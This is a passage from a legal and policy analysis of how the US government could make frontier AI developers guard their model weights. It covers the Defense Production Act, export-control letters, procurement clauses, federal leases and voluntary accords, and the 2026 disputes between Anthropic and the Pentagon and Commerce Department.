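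Rozenshtein compared a retraining order to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a procedural statute that fills gaps in courts' powers, and in one case a magistrate judge in New York refused to give the government a power that Congress had chosen not to grant. The DPA expressly allows compulsion, so the Pentagon would start from a stronger position than the FBI did, though judges might still be reluctant to make a company build something at odds with its own product.

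When the deadline passed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead of issuing a DPA order. That step fits poorly with the claim that the military needed Claude badly enough to compel its supply. Because no order was issued, the episode did not settle how Title I applies to AI models. Bullock expected Anthropic to comply with any order under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and immediately ask a court to suspend it.

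A president could obtain security promises from developers by threatening to use the Defense Production Act, without issuing an order. Baker observed that having a power available is sometimes enough leverage to get a result through consultation, and leading developers other than Anthropic had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. Anthropic's refusal shows that such a threat can fail, at least with a company prepared to lose the government's business.

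Hegseth wanted fewer restrictions on how the military could use a model, whereas a security order would require the developer to protect its commercial weights. Such an order would be easier to defend than forced retraining in one respect, because the developer would keep selling the same model to the same customers, but harder in another, because the government would not be buying anything. It would also be far from a demand for priority access to existing products, and Rozenshtein argues that demands become harder to defend the further they move from such access, especially when courts expect clear authority for major economic steps.

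### A standing duty to secure

A rated order ends when the company fills it, so a permanent duty to protect model weights would have to rest on the allocation power. During the Korean War, the government used this power to divide aluminum, copper and other materials between military and civilian production. Rozenshtein notes that Presidents Trump and Biden both used it during the coronavirus pandemic to direct the supply of vaccines, tests and other medical goods. Baker found that the government had otherwise barely used it since the Korean War, so courts have had few chances to decide how much the words "upon such conditions" allow.

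Commerce's rules allow three kinds of allocation order. A set-aside makes a company reserve capacity for future rated orders, and an allotment caps how much of something it may use. A directive makes a company take or refrain from specified actions, such as stopping production of an item or diverting a facility from one use to another. Directives are the most useful of the three to a government worried about theft. Officials could try to use one to bar a developer from running its model in any data center that falls short of a security standard.

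The developer would have a good argument that a directive requiring only guards and background checks is not an allocation. To allocate something is to decide who gets how much of it, and the president may attach conditions to that decision. This directive would leave the model, the data center and every customer where they were, so there would be no allocation to attach conditions to. Commerce's own rules support the developer's argument. They reserve the allocation power for cases in which supply is too short for rated orders to meet defense needs, or in which rated orders would severely disrupt the economy. A spy who copied the weights would not reduce the Pentagon's supply of the model. Commerce could change its rules, but it would still have to defend the new ones under the statute.

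If an order controls the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, section 101(b) also requires the president to find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to civilian supply. The Act defines materials broadly enough that the term might cover model weights. The government would have more trouble showing that weights are scarce, because anyone can copy the file at almost no cost.

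An order allocating computing power would have a stronger legal basis, because computing power is scarce. During a real shortage, the government could allocate capacity in large data centers and give it only to developers that met a security standard. The security requirement would then be a condition on something the government was actually distributing. This would still be a novel use of the Act, and a developer that owned enough of its own data centers could argue that the government was rationing its own property back to it.

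Congress also weakened the case when it narrowed the Act. The original 1950 law had seven titles and included a power to requisition property. In 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress renewed only three titles and let the requisition power expire. A court could therefore reasonably hesitate to read "allocate" as a power to control how a private company runs its buildings and chooses its staff.

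Congress did provide for protection elsewhere in the Act, through the financing powers in Title III. According to the Congressional Research Service, these let the president make loans for the "protection" of industrial capacity and authorize guarantees of private loans for similar purposes, and both can go to providers of critical infrastructure. A president could use this money to help a developer build a secure data center and write security duties into the loan. The contrast in wording suggests that where Congress wanted companies to protect their plants, it expected to pay them.

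### Voluntary agreements

Section 708 can also help developers that want better security but worry about antitrust law. If rival companies agreed not to rent space from any data center that failed a common security test, the data center's owner might call the agreement an illegal boycott. The president can consult the industry and approve a voluntary agreement after finding that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense. Companies that act within the approved agreement have a defense against antitrust and breach-of-contract claims.

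The attorney general must first find, after consulting the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, that a less anticompetitive arrangement could not reasonably achieve the same purpose. FEMA used the section in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Developers could use it to set a common standard for guarding weights, share the names of suspected infiltrators, or agree not to release a model until all of them had met the standard. The government would take part, so it would learn how each company protected its weights.

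The section 708 power to form voluntary agreements does not depend on the vote due by December 11, but a developer that stays out of an agreement has no duties under it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists section 708 among four sections that do not expire with the rest of the Act, along with the protection from damages in section 707. Section 705, which contains the power to collect information, is not on the list. Its text extends that power for two years after the Act ends, but a company subpoenaed during a lapse would probably contest the subpoena.

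## The case for using export-control orders

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department issued an order against Anthropic under export-control law, and within hours the company had switched off its two most powerful models for all customers worldwide. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic never became an order. The Commerce order did not rest on a contract, which makes export control the only existing power that has bound an unwilling frontier developer. But export control governs who may receive a technology, so a developer can comply by cutting off access, without posting guards or vetting its American employees.

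### How export controls work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of "dual-use" items, those with both civilian and military uses. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2026) counts commercial AI among them. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology. Whether a company needs a license to export a listed item depends on the destination, the recipient and the intended use. The government does not have to own the item or have paid for it, so the condition that stops officials from classifying privately trained weights does not apply.

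In this law, "technology" means information in any form, such as the drawings for a machine tool, that someone needs to develop, produce or use another item. Model weights fit this definition fairly well, since nobody can run the model without them. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them the cleanest fit for export control.

If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the regulations treat the release as a deemed export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, if a company lets a French engineer open a controlled file in San Francisco, it has legally exported the file to France. US citizens and green-card holders do not count as foreign persons, so the company can freely show them the same file.

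Commerce usually imposes a license requirement by publishing a rule. It can also impose one on a single company by sending an is-informed letter, which takes effect at once and without public comment. Rozenshtein notes that Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. A person who willfully violates the controls faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, far more than the maximum under the Defense Production Act.

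Commerce can attach conditions to a license, and breaking a condition is itself a violation. A license for a foreign employee might list the files that person may open. It might also require a technology control plan, in which the company explains how locked rooms, network permissions and access lists will keep the employee away from everything else. These conditions are the closest equivalent in export law to a cleared contractor's duties.

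### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Commerce Department added model weights to its export control list in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule, called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, required licenses to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models, according to the congressional watchdog GAO. The entry for weights, 4E091, covered closed models (those whose developers do not publish the weights) trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Biden's reporting order had used the same threshold.

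Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes large exceptions to the rule. The rule did not cover published weights, or closed models less powerful than the best published ones. Companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries could send weights abroad without applying for a license, except to countries under an arms embargo. In return, they had to store the weights of the most advanced models under strict security conditions. The rule also steered the large chip clusters that could train such models toward countries with a low risk of diversion, and changed the program under which Commerce approves foreign data centers in advance.

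Those storage conditions are a useful precedent because they made permission to move weights depend on physical and digital security. But they applied only outside the United States, so they imposed no duties on a developer that kept its weights in a poorly guarded building in Virginia and didn't send them anywhere.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Commerce announced that it would rescind and replace the rule. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The press release did not repeal the rule, though commentators often describe it as rescinded. BIS sent the White House a final rule to rescind parts of it in February 2026 but withdrew that final rule in March, as Chemical Facility Security News reported in *BIS Withdraws AI Action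 Plan Final Rule* (2026). In late June, Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) still said that BIS was not enforcing the weights entry. Commerce issued another interim rule in November, this one to close a loophole for AI chips, as Dille reported in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026).

### Eighteen days in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had offered only to a limited group, but adds safeguards meant to stop customers from using it for hacking. Three days later, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

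The letter required a license before Anthropic could provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick expressly included deemed exports, so the requirement covered Anthropic's foreign staff as well as its customers. He threatened criminal and civil penalties.

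He relied on two provisions. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Reuters, in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), cited an export-control expert who said Commerce had never used this power before. The second, 15 CFR 744.22(b), lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that someone will divert an item to military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

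Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected that the government was recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow "jailbreak," a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic said the method had found only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

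Rozenshtein relates a different account from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown that the jailbreak could make the model work as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. The dispute over the facts matters for the legal question, but the government was worried about what customers could get the model to do, and neither account concerns how well Anthropic guarded its weights.

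Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 he dropped the Mythos 5 license requirement for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, he noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. On June 30 he withdrew the June 12 controls entirely, after Anthropic had added safeguards. Lutnick explained that the government had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

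Rozenshtein had warned on June 15 that the order might lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw, and the exemption for Anthropic's own staff corrected this problem. Foreign companies and government agencies had also lost access to a frontier model overnight. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* contrasted the secret American criteria with the European Union's AI Act, which publicly states the powers its AI Office can use to evaluate models.

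### Whether Commerce had the power

Most of the legal doubt is about whether giving customers access to a model counts as an export. A customer who types a question into Fable gets an answer, but the weights stay on the company's servers. For years Commerce had told companies that this kind of service was not an export.

BIS (2009) advised a company that renting out computing power over the internet was not subject to the export regulations, because the provider was not sending the user any goods, software or technology. The provider did not have to ask about its customers' nationality. A second opinion, in January 2011, dealt with deemed exports to the foreign staff who run a cloud provider's systems. According to Burns (2013), it reasoned that these staff posed no problem because the provider was not the exporter. That opinion would help Anthropic less than the first, because a developer's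 foreign engineers work with the company's own technology rather than customers' files. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the 2009 reasoning to people who use a program in the cloud without downloading it, and found no export of software.

All three opinions were still on BIS's website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that merely potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The regulations also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

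Commerce could respond that access to a model is equivalent to a transfer because customers can distill it. The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation with working backward from object code, and argues that there is no reason to treat only one of them as a release. The comparison somewhat understates the government's case, given the US agencies' warning about Chinese distillation. Even so, distillation gives the customer a new model, not a copy of Anthropic's weights.

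A more promising theory treats a model's answers as the controlled technology. The 2014 opinion allows for this, because BIS accepted that a cloud service might export technology even when it exports no software. Just Security gives the example of a user in a restricted country who gets a US model to write code for a missile guidance system. That answer plainly reaches the user. But most chatbot answers have nothing to do with controlled items, and Lutnick's letter covered two whole models without identifying which controlled items their answers would help anyone build or use.

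Commerce also restricts what Americans may do for certain foreign users, even when nothing is exported. Under the 2009 opinion, cloud providers would need a license if they knew their service would directly help with missiles or chemical or biological weapons. Section 744.6 of the regulations now also covers support for military-intelligence users in named countries. That section would fit a hosted model better than the export provisions do, though it would hardly justify a ban on every foreigner.

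In January 2026, the House voted 369–22 for the *Remote Access Security Act*, which would supply the missing authority. It would let Commerce control a foreign person's access to an item over a network if use of the item could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. Its supporters mainly want to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips they cannot buy. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) notes that BIS did not then consider cloud services to be exports. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027. A court should not read too much into an unfinished bill, since legislators sometimes write one only to remove doubt, but this one matches what Commerce had been telling companies since 2009.

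Section 744.22 is about military intelligence in named countries, but the letter covered foreigners everywhere, including Canadians and Swedes. The government's justification is diversion: Lutnick wrote that there was a risk of the models reaching military-intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern. An online service makes this easy, since a Chinese agency can open an account through a front company in a friendly country. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding some factual basis, but calls a license requirement for every foreign person, regardless of country or use, unprecedented. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that Lutnick never explained which military-intelligence uses he had in mind.

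Section 4817 is not tied to named countries, so it could support a worldwide control more easily. But it requires the government to identify emerging technologies through an interagency process, with public notice and comment, before Commerce controls them. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed that process for Anthropic's models (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler said at a budget hearing in July that there had been no interagency review and that is-informed letters did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

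Kessler's answer works for section 744.22(b), which lets BIS act by letter. It works less well for section 4817, which mentions such letters as a form of interim control for technologies that the government has already identified. Commerce could therefore act quickly by letter under section 744.22(b), but that section concerns particular countries. Section 4817 could support worldwide controls, but Commerce had skipped the process it calls for. Relying on both sections together does not obviously solve either problem.

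Anthropic might also have invoked an exception for published software. The Harvard Law Review essay calls this plausible, but the argument is hard to reconcile with the stronger one about access. If customers never receive the software, it is hard to say that Anthropic has published it.

Anthropic did not sue over the letter, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. Legion, which had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, filed *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States* in federal court in Washington on June 23. It asked the judge to vacate the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also argued that Fable and its answers are "informational materials," which Congress has exempted from the president's emergency economic powers. That exemption is in a different statute from the one Lutnick used,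 so it would matter mainly if the government invoked those powers instead.

There is no reported ruling in the case. Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued to have it vacated, so the government could now argue that there is nothing left to decide. Legion could reply that Commerce might issue a similar order again. Kessler gave that argument some support at the July hearing, when he said that developers now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models." Legion's challenge would also be difficult because the act exempts decisions Commerce makes under it from the usual statute on judicial review. A challenger has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, and judges tend to defer to officials on national security.

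The text and Commerce's own past opinions support the challengers' argument about access better than the government's. The government has the stronger argument about weights, so a new letter limited to weights would probably survive a challenge.

### What a developer would owe under a license

If Commerce sent a developer that narrower letter, the developer would need a license before any foreign person received the weights of its best model. Customers would be unaffected, because they never receive weights. Foreign researchers who work directly with the weights would have to stop until the developer had a license. The developer would apply for one, and Commerce could require a named access list, a technology control plan, records of every copy and regular audits as conditions of granting it.

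Some of these conditions would affect Americans too. A company cannot show that its foreign engineers stayed out of a file unless its systems record everyone who opens it. Commerce could go further and ask for background checks on all staff with access. For US citizens, that condition would have little connection to exports, but a developer that badly wanted the license might accept it.

The developer could also avoid the conditions by restricting the weights to citizens and green-card holders, since it would then need no license. It would still have to comply with the separate laws against discrimination by nationality. The restriction would be hard for a company that depends on foreign researchers but easy for one that gives few of them access to its weights. Rozenshtein thinks a lasting control on weights would threaten America's lead in AI by driving foreign researchers away.

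The June letter gave Commerce much more leverage because it covered customers as well as staff. A developer that suddenly loses its whole market has a strong reason to settle, and Anthropic made its commitments about protocols and releases within two weeks. Commerce could use a similar letter to extract promises about guards, vetting and inspections. But it would be relying on its most legally contestable authority, and a developer with the money and patience to sue might win. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, objects to emergency orders of this kind because the government has no proportionate remedy to use instead.

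If a developer is not seeking an export license, the government has no license terms to negotiate with it, and the export rules do not require it to protect its weights from theft. If potential access does not count as a release, keeping weights on a badly secured server does not by itself violate the rules. An American employee who copies the weights for a foreign intelligence service commits a serious export crime, but the employer has not exported anything.

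The Remote Access Security Act could change this a little. Its definition of remote access includes access "on a purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis," and it would let Commerce penalize companies that provide such access. Commerce might argue that a developer negligently provided remote access to its weights if its carelessness let a foreign hacker reach them. The bill's sponsors were thinking of rented chips, and a court might well reject the argument. If a court accepted it, developers would have a reason to secure their weights even when they had no license to apply for. But Commerce would be punishing them after a break-in, and the bill gives it no express power to inspect their defenses beforehand.

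## The case for making security a condition of contracts, compute and partnership

Export rules give the Commerce Department no express power to inspect a developer's defenses before a break-in. But the US government is a very large customer, and a customer needs no special power to refuse to buy until the seller allows an inspection. The government also owns land suitable for data centers, runs some of the world's fastest supercomputers, and collects intelligence on foreign hackers that companies cannot easily get elsewhere. It could offer each of these only to developers that promise to guard their model weights.

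The legal argument for this approach is that the government may choose its suppliers, so it needs no new power from Congress. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, points out that agencies can shape what they buy through solicitations, evaluation criteria and contract terms without any authority to license AI. Tillipman means this partly as a warning, because outsiders have trouble seeing or challenging rules that agencies make this way.

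### Security duties on unclassified contracts

The Defense Department already imposes security duties on companies that hold no classified information. Its main tool is a standard contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, which covers sensitive but unclassified information, such as engineering drawings for a military part. A contractor must secure the computer systems that hold this information according to a federal standard, NIST SP 800-171. The version the department uses has 110 requirements, including screening people before giving them access, training staff to notice insider threats and keeping records of what users do.

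A contractor that discovers a cyberattack on these systems must report it within 72 hours. It must also preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days and let the department examine them if asked. Subcontractors that handle the same information take on the same duties.

The department used to rely mainly on contractors' own word that they complied. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which the department began writing into contracts in November 2025, adds checks at three levels:

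| Level | What the contractor handles | What it must do | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nonpublic information about a federal contract | 15 basic safeguards | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | The 110 requirements | The contractor or an accredited assessor, every three years |
| 3 | Controlled unclassified information that state hackers are likelier to target | The 110 requirements and 24 more | The Defense Department, every three years |

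A company official must also affirm each year that the company still complies. A knowingly false statement can expose the company to a suit under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages. For a company with large contracts, that is a serious threat even if it has no security clearance to lose.

Congress has also extended some scrutiny of foreign ownership to unclassified work. Section 847 of the fiscal 2020 defense authorization act requires the Defense Department to assess foreign ownership, control or influence at companies seeking contracts worth more than $5 million. It generally exempts commercial products and services, so it may not cover a developer that sells the Pentagon the same model it sells to other customers.

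The cyber clause and CMMC have a similar gap. They do not apply to purchases made up solely of commercial off-the-shelf items, and they protect only particular categories of information, which normally do not include weights a developer trained with its own money. A developer could therefore earn a CMMC certificate for the network it uses for Pentagon documents while keeping its weights on a less secure one.

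Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, which President Trump signed in December 2025, comes closer to covering model weights, which are included in its definition of the technology. It directs the department to create a framework of cyber and physical security requirements for the AI systems it buys, which must address insider threats, tampering and theft. The department may build the framework onto CMMC, and it had to report its progress to Congress by mid-June 2026.

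Section 1513 comes closest in current procurement law to imposing cleared-contractor duties for weights. But it binds the Defense Department, and suppliers will have no duties under it until the department puts the framework into its acquisition rules and contracts. Even then, a developer could argue, as it could against a rated order, that the requirements cover only the copy the department uses. The department would have a better answer to that argument under section 1513 than under the Defense Production Act, because Congress has told the department to consider theft when buying AI.

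### Reaching developers through their customers

A developer can become subject to federal contract terms without selling the government anything. Suppose a software company builds a tool for the Pentagon that sends users' questions to a developer's model. If the company has promised the Pentagon that its suppliers meet a security standard, it will want the developer to promise to meet that standard. Tillipman describes how such promises can pass through subcontracts, reseller agreements and the terms for renting access to a model.

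The Energy Department already uses a clause of this kind to address political bias. Its 2026 clause on "unbiased" AI applies to subcontractors at every tier, and contractors that break it may lose their contracts. An agency could write a similar clause about the security of model weights if it could connect the clause to what it was buying.

Agencies can also begin with a preference. Tillipman distinguishes a minimum requirement, which a company must meet to win a contract, from a factor that only improves its score. Competitors will often adopt a security measure to gain the extra points, and the agency can then make it compulsory without much protest. FedRAMP, the government's cloud-security program, developed in roughly this way. It started as White House budget office guidance in 2011 and became a practical necessity for selling cloud services to agencies. Congress later wrote it into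 law.

This approach can also be slow. FedRAMP's change from a preference to a requirement took more than a decade, and industry objections delayed CMMC for years and narrowed it. If foreign services are trying to steal weights now, the government may not have that long.

### Land, computing power and intelligence

As a landlord, the federal government can put security terms in its leases. In January 2025, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy Departments to lease federal sites for frontier AI data centers. His order called for security requirements covering the facilities and the model weights stored there. President Trump revoked it that July and issued an order to speed up data center permits.

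The government still offers land, and in July 2025 the Energy Department chose four sites for AI data centers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. The military can also lease out property it does not need, on terms that its leaders think will promote national defense or serve the public interest. That language is broad enough to support requirements for guards, visitor checks and inspections.

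A lease has an advantage over a purchase contract because it lasts for decades and covers a whole building, so it could protect commercial weights whenever the developer keeps them there. But developers usually have many data centers and copy weights to each one that serves customers, so a lease in Idaho would not cover a copy in a rented building in Virginia.

Control over access to the national laboratories' supercomputers gives the government similar leverage. Under the Genesis Mission, which Trump created by executive order in November 2025 to apply AI to science, the Energy Department must vet outside collaborators and set cybersecurity standards for their access to government data, models and computers. A university team may accept almost any terms for that access. Frontier developers have their own large computing clusters, so they need it much less, though they may want the laboratories'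 scientific data.

Classified briefings could be a more attractive incentive, because a developer cannot buy a warning that a foreign service has recruited one of its engineers. The DHS program for critical infrastructure already provides threat information in exchange for a promise to protect that information, and the government could ask for a promise to protect model weights as well. If a developer refused, officials could preserve their leverage by withholding the warning, but that would leave the weights more exposed to theft.

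Testing agreements are the most developed form of partnership. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, evaluates models before and after release. It and its predecessor have had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tillipman. These tests measure what models can do and could reveal that a model is worth stealing, but testers can run them without inspecting the developer's physical security or personnel files.

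### The voluntary arrangements of 2026

Trump built on these agreements when he signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security," on June 2, 2026. The order directs officials to design classified tests for deciding which models are "covered frontier models." The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides after consulting other security officials.

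Under the order's voluntary framework, a developer may ask for that decision while still building a model. It may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The purpose is to let companies that run critical infrastructure strengthen their defenses before hackers can use a similar model against them. In Tillipman's account, the order's security measures concern other organizations' networks, and none of the terms Tillipman describes sets a standard for guarding the developer's weights.

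The order states that its section on the framework does not authorize mandatory licensing. That disclaimer followed a fight over a draft that would have given the government 90 days of access. A signing ceremony was canceled at the last moment after David Sacks and other technology leaders called to object. Twelve days later, Trump signed a version with a 30-day limit. OpenAI promised to comply within days, and Anthropic called the order an important step.

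Officials had to finish the framework by August 1. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had not made it public, leaving it unclear which models it covered and who could see it. If the framework contains terms on weight security, the public cannot judge them.

On June 5 Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which gives the government's preferences more force. It directs defense and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's AI policies. This also covers work those companies do as subcontractors. An agency could use the directive against a contractor that repeatedly defied one of the memorandum's security policies.

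The third arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. At the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

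The accord originally had no deadlines. The White House announced some on December 3, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, listed:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

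These commitments do not mention model weights, staff vetting or foreign investors. A company might include theft in its standards, and a good auditor might ask about it, but a company could meet every deadline while protecting its weights poorly. The pledges remain voluntary, and as Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

### Why critics call it licensing

Conner's title calls the June framework a "de facto" licensing system, and Tillipman explains how it could become one. The NSA director can label a model without a request from its developer, using a threshold the developer may never see. Agencies rarely have the expertise to test a frontier model themselves, so a cautious purchasing officer will prefer one that has been through the government's process. Participation then becomes a credential that companies need for federal sales, despite the order's disclaimer.

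A developer would also have trouble contesting the result. The order creates no rights enforceable in court. A company that loses a contract can challenge the published terms of the competition but may be unable to challenge the classified test behind them. Tillipman proposes that CAISI publish the general method and accredit outside testers, while the NSA contributes secret threat information in a separate annex.

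Calling the framework "licensing" is accurate for a company that depends on federal sales, but a developer that ignores it can still sell its model to banks, hospitals and the public. The government's other powers constrain that choice, however. The June export order against Anthropic gave every developer a reason to stay on good terms with Washington.

### What the government may ask for in return

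A developer that dislikes a security term can turn down the contract, and courts usually treat this freedom as a reason to uphold the term. But under the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, the government may not use a benefit to make someone give up a constitutional right, even if it had no duty to offer the benefit.

The leading modern case is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had offered money to groups fighting HIV and AIDS abroad on condition that they adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Several groups objected, partly because the policy could make it harder to work with sex workers. The Supreme Court ruled for them 6–2. It distinguished conditions that define the program the government is funding from conditions that use the funding to control speech outside that program.

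A requirement that a developer encrypt its weights would probably survive this test, even if it covered commercial copies, because a company has no constitutional right to leave them unencrypted. The doctrine matters more when a security term restricts a right. If an agency bought a chatbot subscription and demanded that the developer's researchers clear all their publications with it, it would be restricting speech that has little to do with the purchase. A demand for unlimited searches of the company's offices could raise a similar objection under the Fourth Amendment. Both demands would be easier to justify for staff who work on the government's copy.

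Ordinary procurement law also allows restrictive conditions only to the extent that the agency needs them or another law authorizes them. In *Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022), a federal appeals court held that President Biden probably could not use his general procurement powers to make contractors' employees get vaccinated against Covid-19. Weight security bears much more directly on the quality of an AI product than vaccination does on the work done under most government contracts. Still, a president who ordered every company with a federal contract to vet its entire staff would face the same legal challenge, and would be safer relying on a specific instruction from Congress such as section 1513.

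### When exclusion becomes punishment

The government tested how far it could punish a supplier for refusing its terms when it excluded Anthropic in February 2026. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), DCSA had already granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and the Defense Department had awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The dispute was about how the military could use Claude, and Hegseth did not complain about the model's security when he met the company on February 24.

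Besides threatening to use the Defense Production Act, Hegseth warned at that meeting that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it kept its limits on military use. Anthropic refused to drop them, and on February 27 Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

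The department used two statutes, so Anthropic filed two cases, both on March 9. As Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, the first statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, covers defense purchasing, and the company challenged that designation in California. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security, and Congress sends challenges under it directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

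The California court temporarily blocked the first designation on March 26. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second, as Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records. The appeals judges thought the possible financial harm to one company was less serious than having a court manage the military's supply of AI during an armed conflict.

Judge Rita Lin decided the California case for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had not given it a fair chance to respond before acting. She also found that Hegseth had exceeded his authority under section 3252 and acted arbitrarily. The government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to support. Officials conceded that Claude was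 no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Lin accepted that the department could choose another vendor, but found that it could not impose a broad ban as punishment.

The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government on September 25 (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work. Judge Gregory Katsas held that the law applies to a developer that openly trains restrictions into its own model, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." He found no retaliation because, in his view, the department had acted on Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not on its opinions. He also held that the need for speed allowed the department to act first and hear the company's objections afterward.

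In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read "manipulate" alongside the other words in the law, such as "sabotage," and concluded that it requires deception or an intent to subvert. She warned that under a broader reading, the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the technology trade association CCIA also objected to the uncertainty the ruling creates for contractors.

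The two decisions are compatible on the statutes, because the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower section 3252. They are harder to reconcile on retaliation, where the judges drew different conclusions from largely the same events. For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favored the executive.

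If the September ruling is upheld, the department could probably exclude a developer that refused a reasonable security term. That would be easier to defend than the exclusion of Anthropic. A foreign spy inside a badly protected network could alter a model before the Pentagon received it, which is sabotage even on Henderson's reading. The 2018 law applies less clearly to theft alone, because copying the weights does not change how the Pentagon's copy works.

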